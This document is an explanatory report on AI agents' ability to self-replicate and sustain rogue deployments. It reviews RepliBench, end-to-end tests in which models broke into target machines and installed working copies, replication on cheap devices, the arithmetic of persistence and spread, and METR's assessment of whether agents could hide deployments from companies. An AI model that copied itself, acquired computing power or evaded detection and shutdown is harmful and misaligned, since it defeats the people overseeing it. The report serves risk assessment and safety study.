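Agents that divide up the work also depend on one another. If one earns money, another maintains the computers and a third looks for new ones, the loss of any of the three can bring down the rest. A larger group can cover for each loss. Ecologists call a similar pattern in animals an Allee effect, in which a population that is too small shrinks even where a larger one would grow. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a population threshold of this kind for AI agents. If so, the simple model overestimates small groups' chances of survival and underestimates those of large groups.

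### What tests of self-replication measured

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, was the first broad test of these abilities. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing copies on new computers, getting money or computing power, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control. Seven models attempted tasks from 20 families. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the families, and on nine when tested only on the hardest version of each task.

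Those scores are out of date, because many stronger models have appeared since. The models were good at using the websites of computing providers, but all of them failed a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up robust, persistent deployments from scratch. Failure on an essential task was evidence that a model could not replicate by itself. Because AISI tested the component tasks separately, success on all of them would not have proved that it could.

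Pass@10 is a sensible score for obtaining weights, because an agent may need to do that only once. It is a much weaker measure of persistence, which requires the agent to keep succeeding. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% success rate per attempt has a pass@10 of 50%. An agent with a 6.7% chance of keeping its deployment running each day would probably lose it on the first day.

Researchers then began to test replication from start to finish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gave an agent direct access to another computer. Air and colleagues report that a model in this study with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) installed a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. When they ran their own tests for the research organisation Palisade, the agent first had to break into the other computer.

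| Model | Release | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Opus 4 broke in every time but could rarely get a copy running afterwards, so almost all of the improvement from 6% to 81% came in moving a large model and getting it to run. OpenAI's models also improved, from 0 of 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 of 36 with GPT-5.4, not counting runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all its runs.

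The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The test therefore measured whether they could install a model, not whether they could steal their own weights, which they would have to do before copying themselves. Downloadable models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%.

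Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. The success rate was 9% for the second generation and 6% for the third, on different targets. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction. Without human intervention, it then spread through three more computers in succession, on three continents in all, in two hours and 41 minutes. This one successful chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often other attempts would fail.

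A line of copies can grow even if only 6% of replication attempts succeed, because each copy can try many times. The line grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before it is lost, which takes about 17 attempts at that rate. The researchers put a successful replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would produce about 14 new copies. If refusals count as failures, the third generation's success rate falls to 1.4%, which would still give more than three new copies.

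That calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, but there may be very few. Each target in the test had a deliberate weakness, no security software, and enough computing power to run the model, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Real companies have more defences, and only a small share of computers connected to the internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle. They also counted a copy as successful once it answered requests, so the 81% doesn't measure how many copies would still be running a week later.

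Smaller models could increase the number of usable machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic with cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026.

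The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports objections that the experiments were too simple, ran the controlling model on other hardware and did not demonstrate self-replication. The second objection matters for persistence because people can shut down a whole population at a single point if it depends on a model running elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman warn of a future in which the devices can run everything themselves, leaving no such point.

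They expect the spread to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. If it doubled every five days, one device could become a million in about 100 days. To stop that growth, people would have to clean an extra 13% or so of the infected devices every day. That might be feasible if one update could repair most of them automatically, but probably not if millions of owners had to repair their devices by hand.

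None of these tests measures the daily risk of losing a deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer by simulating an environment where an automatic process periodically shuts down services, so agents work under a constant threat of termination. Measuring the risk directly would mean leaving agents running in a defended test environment and recording how long they last.

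Such a test could need few runs to show that agents cannot yet persist. If an agent had at least a 10% chance of lasting a year, with a constant daily risk of failure, its chance of failing within the first 30 days would be 17% or less. Two independent deployments would both fail that soon at most 3% of the time. For a one-off event, by contrast, ruling out even a 5% chance of success in 100 attempts took about 5,800 straight failures. But the calculation for persistence assumes that every deployment faces the same risk. If one in ten deployments is durable from the start and the rest fail early, a test of ten would include no durable ones about 35% of the time, and the testers would miss the danger.

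### How robust rogue deployments could be

METR set out its threat model of rogue replication in 2024. Air and colleagues report that AI developers have gradually given less weight to the ability to replicate in their safety policies. In an early version of Anthropic's policy, this ability triggered stronger safeguards. The 2024 version treated it as a checkpoint that did not by itself require stronger safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release.

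Replication alone does not make agents robust, so one working copy need not be treated as proof of danger. The ability to replicate is still worth tracking, because it rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart and because replacement copies make an unreliable agent hard to remove.

METR's study of February and March 2026 covered agents inside four AI companies, where they already have computers to run on and often have an employee's permissions. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It judged that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

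These limits are consistent with 80,000 Hours' explanation that, to survive, a rogue agent would have to get a long chain of things right over several weeks without one catastrophic mistake. Each extra day and each extra copy adds evidence that an investigator could find. Agents also work best when they can easily check their progress, but an agent in hiding may not learn of a mistake until the company has acted on it.

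David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's defences from inside, thought the company would catch a rogue model within a few days, or at most weeks. Suppose half of all deployments survived for two weeks, the generous end of that estimate. The daily risk of being caught would be about 4.8%, and the chance of lasting a year about one in 70 million. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, the daily risk would have to be less than a hundredth of that. Rein's estimate is one person's judgement of one company, but even if it is too low by a factor of five, such a deployment would almost certainly not last a year.

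A deployment might need to last only a few days. The most likely motive that 80,000 Hours identifies is a modest one, in which an agent under pressure to finish a hard task takes extra computing power to do it. The agent would no longer need the deployment once the task was complete. The deployment's effects might also be temporary, since Rein expected the company to find and reverse most of what a rogue model had done before it was caught. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

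The conclusion also applied to a short period. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment from August to October. METR has published related work from this period but does not appear to have issued a new judgement on robustness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the speed of research, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

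Since then, agents have become much better at breaking into networks, as both Astra models showed on Zero Energy. That should make deployments easier to start and lost machines easier to replace. The evidence on staying hidden is less alarming, since GPT-6 Astra did barely better than its predecessor on Irregular's exercises in evading detection. If agents keep improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, small deployments will become common well before durable ones. Even so, the March conclusion won't be safe to rely on for much longer, because copying, income and hosting can all improve without any single agent becoming more careful.
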